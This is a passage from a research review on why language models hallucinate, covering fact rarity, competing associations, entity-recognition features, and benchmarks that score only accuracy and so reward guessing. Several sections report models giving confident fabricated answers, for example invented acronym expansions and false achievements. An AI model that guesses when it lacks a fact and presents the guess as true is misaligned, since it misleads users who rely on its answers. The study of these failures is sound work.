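They first trained models from scratch on artificial sequences, with P between 2 and 100, and then used the fitted curves to predict the errors of models fine-tuned on invented facts. The predictions were off by 8% on average. In the fine-tuning data, the rarer fact is always stated once, while its rival is stated from 2 to 100 times. Since the rarer fact's exposure never changes, the increase in errors must come from the rival. However, a fact stated once is as rare as a fact can be, so the experiment doesn't support their further claim that dominant facts can overshadow ones that aren't rare.

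The evidence from a real training corpus is much more limited. Zhang and colleagues questioned OLMo-7B and counted mentions in Dolma, its public training text. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, the model listed Fei-Fei Li but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions for men and none for women. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein, and affirmative statements outnumbered negative ones by 11,365 to 7,265. They report five such prompts, with no error rates and no comparison with balanced cases, so the examples illustrate overshadowing but don't test the law. The formula is also undefined for the first example, because calculating P would require dividing by zero.

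*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) explains how ordinary training could cause stronger associations to crowd out the right answer. Suppose "Brand A's shoes are red" appears 1,000 times as often in the training text as "Brand B's shoes are blue". A model can greatly reduce its loss by linking "shoes are" with "red" and ignoring the brand.

To counter this, Liu and colleagues identified the wrong answers to which a model assigned the highest probability and trained it to prefer the right ones. On PopQA, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 13% to 38%, compared with 30% for further training on the facts alone. The gain suggests that the wrong answers were crowding out the right ones, although the method also reinforces the right answers directly, which may explain some of the gain.

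Errors of the red-shoe kind would count as *unassociated* in Cheang and colleagues' test, because the answer doesn't depend on the name and blocking the name would hardly change it. Their unassociated group may therefore include both errors where the model has no information about the fact and errors where it has read the fact but gives a more common answer to the same sort of question. The figure of 16% for LLaMA covers only competing answers linked to the subject, so crowding out may be more common than that.

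### Changing how often a model reads the rival fact

*When the Wrong Key Wins* reports the most carefully controlled exposure experiment, which used 50 pairs of invented people and 40 training sentences about each person. One person in each pair had a weak link to one institution and a strong link to another, and the other person had the reverse. The weak link always appeared in 2 sentences, and the strong link in 2 to 28, depending on the "dose". Neutral sentences made up the rest, so both people had the same total exposure and neither was more famous than the other.

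After further training on these sentences, each model read short biographies of both people and a question that fitted only one of them. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it could not help the model identify the right person. The researchers measured how much more the model favoured the wrong person when the institution was strongly linked to that person than when it was strongly linked to the right one. The scores are differences in average log-probability per token, averaged over three runs.

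| Sentences for the strong link | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| 28 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.564 |

The preference for the wrong person grew with the dose in all three models. If the logarithms are natural, the largest dose multiplied the wrong name's relative probability by about 1.8 per token in Ministral but by only 1.07 in Llama. This is good evidence that unequal exposure can bias a model's choice even when the prompt contains all the information it needs. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because the scores measure preference, which can shift slightly toward the wrong person while the model still chooses the right one.

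In a second experiment, the researchers took 91 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly and in which one phrase favoured the right person and another favoured the wrong one. When they neutralised the phrase favouring the wrong person, the share of right answers in repeated attempts rose from 37.9% to 52.4%. Neutralising an unrelated phrase of the same length left it at 38.0%. The competing association therefore contributed to the errors on these questions, but the researchers had chosen them because they contained such a conflict.

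The paper also gives a rough idea of how common this is elsewhere. It classifies errors by testing models separately on the relevant knowledge and by repeating the questions. On TriviaQA, 11% of errors occurred because something in the question distracted a model from a fact it had. Another 37% came from missing knowledge, and 48% from "wrong knowledge", where the model consistently gave a false answer. If only the 37% count as cases of little information, the share reading fails on this benchmark. But a model can consistently give a false answer because the true one was rare in its training data, so some of the 48% may also be cases of little information.

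### Shortcuts that come from frequency

Most of the same researchers had set out the theory behind these experiments in July. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat a wrong answer as a shortcut, a path from the prompt to an answer that was more common in training than the correct path. In simplified form, their main result is:

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ frequency of the shortcut / frequency of the correct path

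If the shortcut was nine times as frequent, it should receive at least about nine times the probability. This result assumes that once the prompt has suggested two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. The result follows largely from that assumption, because if the prompt can't favour either candidate, the more frequent one must receive more probability. Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a simplification and also derive a version in which evidence in the prompt has a limited effect.

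The test consisted of 2,925 questions about pairs of very similar scientists. In one, the model has to choose between Edward Witten and Albert Einstein. The description fits both until the last detail, that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

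The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, for example whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. The model answered both questions correctly for 36% to 80% of the pairs it had got wrong, depending on which model was tested and its settings. Missing knowledge can't easily explain these errors. But the separate questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model guessing at random would get both right a quarter of the time, and luck could account for much of the lower figures.

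The simplest version of the theory, that models generally prefer famous names, can't explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors. GPT-5.2, at its higher reasoning setting, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the strength of particular links, such as the one between a scientist and an award. This is plausible, but they could not count such links because the models' training data is private. The study also doesn't measure how common these errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately picked scientists who are easy to confuse.

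### Is relative rarity still a lack of information?

A defender of the conjecture can reply that the model still has too little information about a crowded-out fact, because that fact appeared less often in the training data than the competing one. Pezeshkpour's KL score would support this reply, because under it a confident wrong answer usually counts as a sign of little information.

This view comes close to making the conjecture true by definition. Under greedy decoding, a wrong answer can appear only if some wrong token was more probable than the right one. If being less probable than a wrong answer is enough to count as "little information", almost every error will confirm the conjecture. Testing it requires a measure of information that doesn't depend on the competing answers, such as the number of times the fact appeared during training.

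With such a count, an experiment could vary the two exposures separately. The table compares the extreme predictions, using invented numbers.

| Statements of the right fact | Statements of the rival | If only the fact's own exposure matters | If only the ratio matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | Many errors | Few errors |
| 10 | 1,000 | Many errors | Many errors |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Few errors | Few errors |
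| 1,000 | 100,000 | Few errors | Many errors |

The existing experiments resemble the first two rows. They keep the weaker fact rare and add statements of its rival, and the resulting changes show that how often the model has read the fact is not all that matters. The experiment in the last row would show whether a rival can also crowd out a fact that the model has read many times, as the Obama example assumes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the experiment with fictional people tested this.

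An easier check is to prevent the model from giving the wrong answer it favors and see what it gives instead. If the model has the right answer and a stronger association is blocking it, the right answer should rank close behind. The rankings in *The Alignment Paradox* suggest that this is often true on TriviaQA but not on PopQA, where removing the first choice would usually have produced another wrong answer.

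## The view that the failure lies in answering instead of declining

The explanations so far address why a model fails to produce the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one when it could say that it doesn't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and none declined to answer. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

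On this view, a lack of information does no harm by itself. The share of questions that a model gets wrong is the product of two numbers:

wrong answers = share of questions not answered correctly × share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer

Suppose one model fails to answer 40% of questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 90% of those, so it is wrong 36% of the time. Another fails on 60% but declines to answer 90% of those, so it is wrong 6% of the time. The second model has less information but hallucinates a sixth as often.

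Low information raises the first number. Its effect on the second depends on how well the model can distinguish facts it has learned from facts it hasn't, and on how likely it is to guess when uncertain. If a model always declined when it lacked a fact, the conjecture would be false, because its only errors would be about facts it had learned.

### Features that mark a name as known or unknown

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for a signal that could indicate when to decline. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone.

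They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features that were active for one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responds to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

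To see whether these features affect behaviour, they strengthened or removed them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe.

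The features came from the base model, which had only been pretrained. Gemma's developers later included examples of declining to answer in its training data, and this seems to have linked refusals to a signal that was already there.

The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The interventions were also very strong, at about twice the size of the model's normal hidden state, so they show what the features can do but not how much they influence the model in ordinary use. In addition, strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model uses to retrieve facts about it. The experiment therefore can't fully separate a failure to decline from a failure to retrieve.

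The features also concern entities, not facts, so Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones just before a chat model began to answer. The best one had an AUC of 0.73, which is useful but would miss many errors. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is undisclosed or unknown, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

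### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features leads the model to say it can't answer, and this group seems to be active by default in any conversation with a user. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features are active and the model answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the first group stays active and the model apologises that it can't say.

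The default appears to come from training after pretraining. When given an unfinished sentence about Batkin's sport outside the conversation format, the model continued it with "pickleball".

The researchers tested the mechanism by changing the features directly. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes made it respond with words suggesting uncertainty. But activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

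The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. This is good evidence about one error, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations arise in the same way.

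If the mechanism is common, a model should hallucinate most about moderately well-known people, whose names it recognises but about whom it has learned little. It would decline questions about people it doesn't recognise and correctly answer most questions about very famous ones. The rate reading of the conjecture would then be false if "information" meant information about the subject. It could still be true if "information" meant information about the particular fact, because the model had little information about Karpathy's papers compared with what it needed to answer.

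### Recognition without reliable facts

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows a very clear gap between recognising someone and knowing facts about them. It tested four versions of Bielik, a family of Polish models, with between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters. The test used the names of famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. For people, the prompt asked for one sentence saying who the person was.

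He measured how concentrated a model's activity was at the end of the prompt, before it wrote anything. If *a*(*i*) is the activity of neuron *i* in a layer, the calculation is:

p(i) = a(i)² / Σ a(j)²

concentration = Σ p(i)²

Four equally active neurons give a concentration of 0.25, and a single active neuron gives 1. He also calculated the entropy of the same values. In every model, at least one of the two measures separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. The table compares this separation with the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct.

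| Model size | Separation of famous from invented athletes (AUC) | All five answers correct, strict marking | All five answers correct, marking of key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's internal activity distinguished the famous names, but under strict marking the model wasn't consistently right about any athlete. The small models often identified the person correctly and then added a false achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

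The strict scores probably exaggerate the problem. The judge, another language model, had only a one-line instruction, and some answers failed because they reached the length limit or because a program couldn't read the verdict. Marking key facts is fairer and shows the same rise with model size. Famous names are also easy to tell from invented ones, so near-perfect separation doesn't mean the small models recognised people as well as the large ones did. However, separation was at least as good between famous and obscure real athletes, with AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00, so it didn't depend on invented names looking odd.

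The models hardly ever used this signal to decline. Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, 1,680 of which concerned people who were obscure or did not exist. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B declined in all five attempts for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models.

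Gemma's results also give some support to the idea that errors peak at middling familiarity. Under strict marking, it was fully correct about 7 famous athletes, and it declined every time for 7 others. For each of the remaining 28, it either gave at least one answer that was not accepted as correct or mixed refusals with correct answers. It attempted an answer at least once for only 14 of the obscure athletes and 18 of the invented ones, so it may have made false statements about more of the famous athletes than of the obscure ones. Many of the famous athletes are known mainly in Poland, so Gemma could have recognised their names without knowing much else. The figure of 28 is uncertain because the marking was strict, and a count of false statements in each group would be better evidence.

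Recognition poorly predicted whether an answer about a famous athlete was correct. Neither the concentration measures nor a trained probe consistently separated right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy seemed to do better, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But that test included the obscure and invented athletes, so semantic entropy may have scored well partly by picking up unfamiliar names. The models may be able to detect an unfamiliar name, but this study gives little evidence that they can detect which facts they lack about a familiar one.

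### Training on facts the model doesn't have

Even later training meant to teach facts can teach a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite the study that introduced the SliCK grades, in which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that fine-tuning on new information could reduce hallucination at first but increase it later.

One possible explanation is that the training also teaches the model to guess. Suppose a training example gives the birthplace of someone the model has never read about. The model can match the example only by naming a specific city without any prior knowledge to support it. If it sees enough examples like this, it may learn to name a city whenever someone asks for a birthplace. An example about a person it already knows teaches it to state what it has stored, which is safer. The same training set could therefore make one model more likely to guess and another more accurate,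 depending on what each had learned before.

If this is right, training a model on unfamiliar questions paired with refusals should have the opposite effect. The experiment by Cheang and colleagues fits this prediction. After such training, LLaMA declined most questions that would have led to unassociated errors, but far fewer of those that would have led to associated errors. Training can change how a model responds to a signal of ignorance, but this works less well when the signal is weak or missing.

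### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Developers also choose between models and training methods by their scores on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam on which a student loses nothing by guessing. They imagine two models that are the same except that, whenever they are unsure, one declines and the other guesses. The model that guesses will score higher because some of its guesses will be right.

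A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score for answering is:

expected score = p − L(1 − p)

Declining scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). For a model that is 30% confident, and whose confidence is accurate, the scores are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Score for declining | Confidence above which answering pays |
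|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | 0 | 90% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should guess however unsure it is. If it is 30% confident, declining is better once the penalty exceeds about 0.43 points. A benchmark can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a model gets three quarters of a point for declining and nothing for a wrong answer, it should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

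Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives a little, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a helpful answer containing some false statements.

They also compared two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer were penalized by one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2.

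The clearest evidence for the view came from telling the models that there was no penalty and that they should always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose to 21.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose almost fourfold, to 76.7%. The instruction alone caused this change, since the model's weights, and so the information in them, were the same as before.

These figures also show that GPT-5-mini had chosen fairly well when to decline. It was right on 43% of the questions it first chose to answer. The instruction led it to answer about another 62% of the questions in the set, but the share of the set it answered correctly rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its original answers stayed about as accurate, about 9% of the extra ones were correct.

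Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way of reducing errors in four leading models. Each model answered each question twice, checked whether the answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. The table gives percentages of all SimpleQA questions, and the percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right normally | Right with the check | Wrong normally | Wrong with the check |
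|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the check improved scores at every penalty they tried, including zero. With no penalty, they had the models choose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

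Stating a penalty also made the models decline more often, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

This is strong evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing and that models can guess more or less when told to. It is weaker evidence that benchmarks are the reason models hallucinate. To show that, researchers would have to train similar models under different scoring rules and compare their errors. Models also guess before anyone has selected them by benchmark score, as Claude did when it continued the sentence about Michael Batkin. The incentive better explains why hallucination persists after later training than where it comes from.

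### Current rates and their denominators

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers but not declining. Jackson and colleagues designed its main score to add one point for each right answer and subtract one for each wrong answer. The score runs from −100 to 100, and its scoring rule corresponds to the 50% threshold in the earlier table.

In the version introduced in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon. Since the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, these figures imply that Carbon answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, answering 68% correctly, but it answers 22% wrongly, more than four times Carbon's share.

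The benchmark's hallucination rate is the second factor in the product at the start of this section, so it mostly measures how readily a model guesses. The next table shows it alongside the two other common rates, with published figures where they exist and calculated ones elsewhere.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of those not answered correctly | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
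|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 21% | 77% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16% | 21% | 25% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, original AA-Omniscience | 54% | 41% | 88% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

Fable 5.1's hallucination rate can be 69%, 24% or 22% for the same answers, depending on the denominator. Confusing the denominators can produce impossible results. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but describes the second figure as a share of all answers, which would make the two add up to 142%.

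The choice can also reverse a ranking. A model that answered 95% of questions correctly and the other 5% incorrectly would have a hallucination rate of 100% on AA-Omniscience. A model that answered 5% correctly, got 10% wrong and declined the rest would have a rate of about 11%, although it gave twice as many wrong answers. The benchmark's rate is useful for studying abstention, but the share of all questions answered incorrectly is a better measure of how often a model will mislead its users.

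Most of the drop in wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 4 Carbon came from declining instead of guessing. The older model got 41% of all answers wrong. With Carbon's accuracy but the older model's rate of 88%, about 36% would be wrong. Carbon's lower rate brings this down to 5%. This calculation is approximate because the newer version of the test removed some questions that had become too easy.

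OpenAI's models show a similar change on the original questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. OpenAI's own figures are far lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the launch post first gave Astra a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, and its figure for Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. The 2% and 51% figures for Astra measure different things. AA-Omniscience's rates are higher than a typical user would see because it uses deliberately difficult questions and excludes correct answers from the denominator.

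SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, also allows different scoring. Google's score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones, which works out as:

F1 = 2 × right answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

Under this rule, a guess raises the model's expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model that scores 50% should guess when it is 30% confident, but one that scores 70% should decline. The rule therefore discourages only the guesses least likely to be right, and the confidence needed to justify a guess is higher for better models.

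Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of leading models, reports plain accuracy instead on its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Since 27 August 2026, it has also instructed models not to abstain. This makes the score a better measure of what models can recall, because a cautious model no longer loses points by declining. But the results can't show how often the same models would hallucinate if they could decline.

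### Do models that know more guess less?

The benchmark results give little reason to think so. When AA-Omniscience launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most accurate models, but Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In Artificial Analysis's later results on the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%. A model with only a billion parameters is unlikely to answer many of the questions correctly, so its rate is probably low because it declines nearly all the others.

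More knowledge could make guessing more common. A model trained on text about more people will recognise more names, and this recognition can suppress a refusal even when the model lacks the fact asked for. The questions it still can't answer may therefore include many about familiar subjects. This might partly explain Fable 5.1's high rate, but Gemini 4 Carbon answers many questions correctly and still declines most of those it can't answer.

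Comparing models on the questions they fail is also slightly unfair, because each model fails on different ones. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, reduce this problem by choosing questions that models should be unable, or very unlikely, to answer. Their 3,000 questions concern invented entities, events after a model's training ended, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. The overall score combines declining or hedging, avoiding false statements, and giving confidence ratings that match accuracy. Fourteen models scored between 0.31 and 0.81.

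All of these models were very good at finding information in a document, so this ability can't explain the differences. But this is a weak test of whether knowledge matters, because reading a document doesn't require stored facts, and a measure on which nearly every model does well can't explain much variation. The wide range of scores is better evidence that developers can make otherwise capable models differ greatly in how readily they decline.

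### Errors that remain when models decline

Declining can't prevent every hallucination, because a model needs some sign that its answer may be wrong. In the test that compared two answers, the models still answered between 9% and 20% of all questions incorrectly. These remaining errors were about a third of the original errors for three of the models and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Some pairs may have agreed by chance, but others were probably consistent errors of the kind that semantic entropy misses. Such errors could come from a competing association or from a false statement that the model can't distinguish from a fact.

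Under the share reading, the conjecture could be true of a model that always guesses but become false once the model learns to decline. Suppose that 70 of a model's 100 errors are guesses about facts on which it has little information, and the other 30 are confident errors about facts on which it has more. Training that prevents 90% of the guesses but none of the confident errors would leave 7 guesses and 30 confident errors. The share of errors about facts on which the model has little information would fall from 70% to 19%, although the model had learned no new facts.

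## Where the views disagree, and tests that would decide between them

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one view. When a model gives the wrong birthplace for an obscure poet, the right one may have been missing from its training data, or the model may have failed to store or recall it. Either way, it could have declined to answer. We can't tell what happened from the wrong answer alone, but the views disagree on three points that experiments could settle.

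### Three disagreements

One disagreement is about whether a model that lacks information about a fact has failed to store it or can't recall it. If only storage matters, two facts that a model has stored equally well should have the same error rate, even if it read one of them a thousand times as often. If exposure also makes a stored fact easier to recall, the model should make fewer errors on the more common one. And if having information means being able to recall it, the conjecture is little more than the claim that models give wrong answers to questions they can't answer.

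The views also disagree about whether errors come from a weak link to the right answer or a strong link to a wrong one. A model that says Obama was born in Chicago may link him too weakly to Honolulu or too strongly to Chicago. If only the link to the right answer matters, adding training documents about Obama's life in Chicago should not cause errors as long as the documents about Honolulu stay the same. If the link to the wrong answer matters too, the extra documents should cause errors, perhaps even in a model trained on many documents about Honolulu.

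The views also disagree about whether having little information about a fact leads a model to make false statements when it can decline to answer. On the rarity view, a model is more likely to say something false because it has read little about the fact. On the view that the fault lies in answering, a model that lacks information can either guess or decline, and its training determines which it does.

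### What each view predicts

The table shows what each view predicts if it describes the main cause of error. A model fails by definition on facts it has encoded but can't recall, so the column for those facts shows how common they should be under each view.

| View | Rare facts | Popular facts with strong rivals | Encoded but unrecalled facts | Fictional entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Many errors | Few errors | Uncommon | Many errors, with answers that vary |
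| Limited memory | Many errors, but fewer in larger models | Few errors | Uncommon | Some false answers that look as certain as true ones |
| Failed retrieval | Many errors, which hints or rewording often correct | Errors that depend on the wording | Common | No prediction, because there is nothing to retrieve |
| Competing associations | Many errors, because most rivals are more common | Many errors | Common, with the rival as the usual answer | Errors where the name suggests an answer |
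| Failure to decline | Errors or abstentions, depending on training | Errors, because a familiar name discourages declining | No prediction | Errors or abstentions, depending on training |

Most studies have looked at rare facts, which are the least useful for choosing between the views. All five views predict that a model that guesses will get many of them wrong, so these errors support the rate reading of the conjecture without showing why it is true. Popular facts with strong rivals are more informative because the rarity view and the competing-associations view make opposite predictions about them. Fictional entities are useful because no model can have information about them, so differences in how models answer questions about them can't come from differences in what the models know.

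Each view could also be right about some errors. A good test would therefore estimate how many errors each one explains.

### Circular measurement

The easiest mistake is to use the same answers to measure both what a model knows and how often it errs. For example, a model might answer each question correctly half the time, at random. If a researcher asks each question once and calls a fact "unknown" when the answer is wrong, the error rate in those answers is 100% for unknown facts and 0% for known ones. This looks like perfect support for the conjecture, but the definition of "unknown" guarantees it. If the researcher asks every question again and counts errors only in the new answers, both rates are about 50%.

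New answers solve only part of the problem. A model that couldn't retrieve a fact the first time will probably fail again, so "unknown" facts will have a higher error rate even if the model has stored all of them. Counting the training documents that mention a fact avoids this, because the count doesn't depend on the model's answers.

### Guessable answers

A test can also count a model's correct guess as knowledge. According to *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024), "Jazz" is the answer to more than 70% of LAMA's questions about genre, so a model that always answered "Jazz" would get most of them right.

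Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured the effect with a set of questions similar to LAMA's, but in which every answer to a given relation is equally common. BERT ranked the right answer first for 30% of LAMA's questions but only 16% of the new ones. The distribution of its guesses hardly changed. For each relation, BERT gave one of its five most common predictions for 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in the new set, although the five most common right answers in the new set were correct for only 8% of its questions.

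A model can also guess a fact correctly from a name. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 facts that researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts, such as inferring Sweden from a Swedish-sounding name, and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorised.

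Guessing distorts a test of the conjecture when questions that are easier to guess also have higher exposure. This is likely, because documents mention people alongside countries far more often than alongside exact dates of birth. The invented results below are for 200 questions, half about citizenship and half about birth dates.

| Documents with subject and answer | Citizenship: wrong answers | Birth date: wrong answers | All questions: wrong answers |
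|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 4 of 20 (20%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| Many | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Within each type of question, the number of documents makes no difference to the error rate. Overall, though, the error rate is more than twice as high for facts with few documents, and the correlation between having many documents and a wrong answer is −0.36. With 200 questions, chance would almost never produce a correlation that strong. It arises only because most of the questions with many documents are the easily guessed ones about citizenship.

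Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, use a standard correction for this kind of problem. It calculates the error rate that each exposure group would have if both groups contained the same mix of questions:

adjusted error rate = Σ (error rate for a question type) × (that type's share of all questions)

Each type makes up half of the questions here, so the adjusted rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50% in both rows, and exposure no longer appears to have an effect.

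Controlling for the relation is a rough solution, because some answers to the same kind of question are easier to guess than others. A better measure is how often the model still gives the right answer when an invented name replaces the real one. For Jean Marais, the invented name should also sound French. If the model still answers "French", his native language was easy to guess.

### Names, samples and forced answers

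The subject's popularity can also affect how good the question is. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same facts using different names for the subject. In a pilot with Pythia-12B, the results were inconsistent for 23.7% of name pairs. For example, the model answered baseball when asked which sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered soccer when the question used the name Pepillo II. If the training text mostly uses one name for an obscure person and the question uses another, a naming problem will look like an effect of rarity.

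The answer key may also be less reliable for obscure subjects, because they are more likely to share a name with someone else and fewer people probably check their database entries. Nishida and colleagues removed subjects that shared a name with another entity. They also removed subjects whose Wikipedia pages had no views for a year, but a test of the conjecture needs to include some of these.

A sample of only popular entities has the same weakness, but worse. Pezeshkpour's 2023 test used such a sample, so it is hard to tell whether his odd results for locations reflect what the models knew or which facts he chose.

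Many tests also force the model to answer. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 rare facts right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 60. On 100 common facts, it gets 75 right and 20 wrong and declines 5. Its accuracy is much higher on the common facts, but it makes 20 false statements about each set. A test that forced it to guess would probably report many more hallucinations about the rare facts.

### A workable design

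A better test would start with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo. The researchers would choose several thousand facts from about ten relations, ranging from facts that appear in one or two documents to facts that appear in tens of thousands. They would include obscure facts about famous people to separate exposure to a fact from the fame of its subject. The sample has to be large because a study needs about 1,100 facts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 25%.

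They would then count the documents that mention each subject together with the right answer. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, built an index of Dolma that could count 100 entities in 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search. They added up the mentions of each entity under all its names. *LMEnt* (2025) indexes Wikipedia by entity, so a search for Buffalo, New York, can leave out other things called Buffalo. It also comes with models trained on the indexed text. With either method, the researchers should read some of the documents for each relation to estimate how many state the fact.

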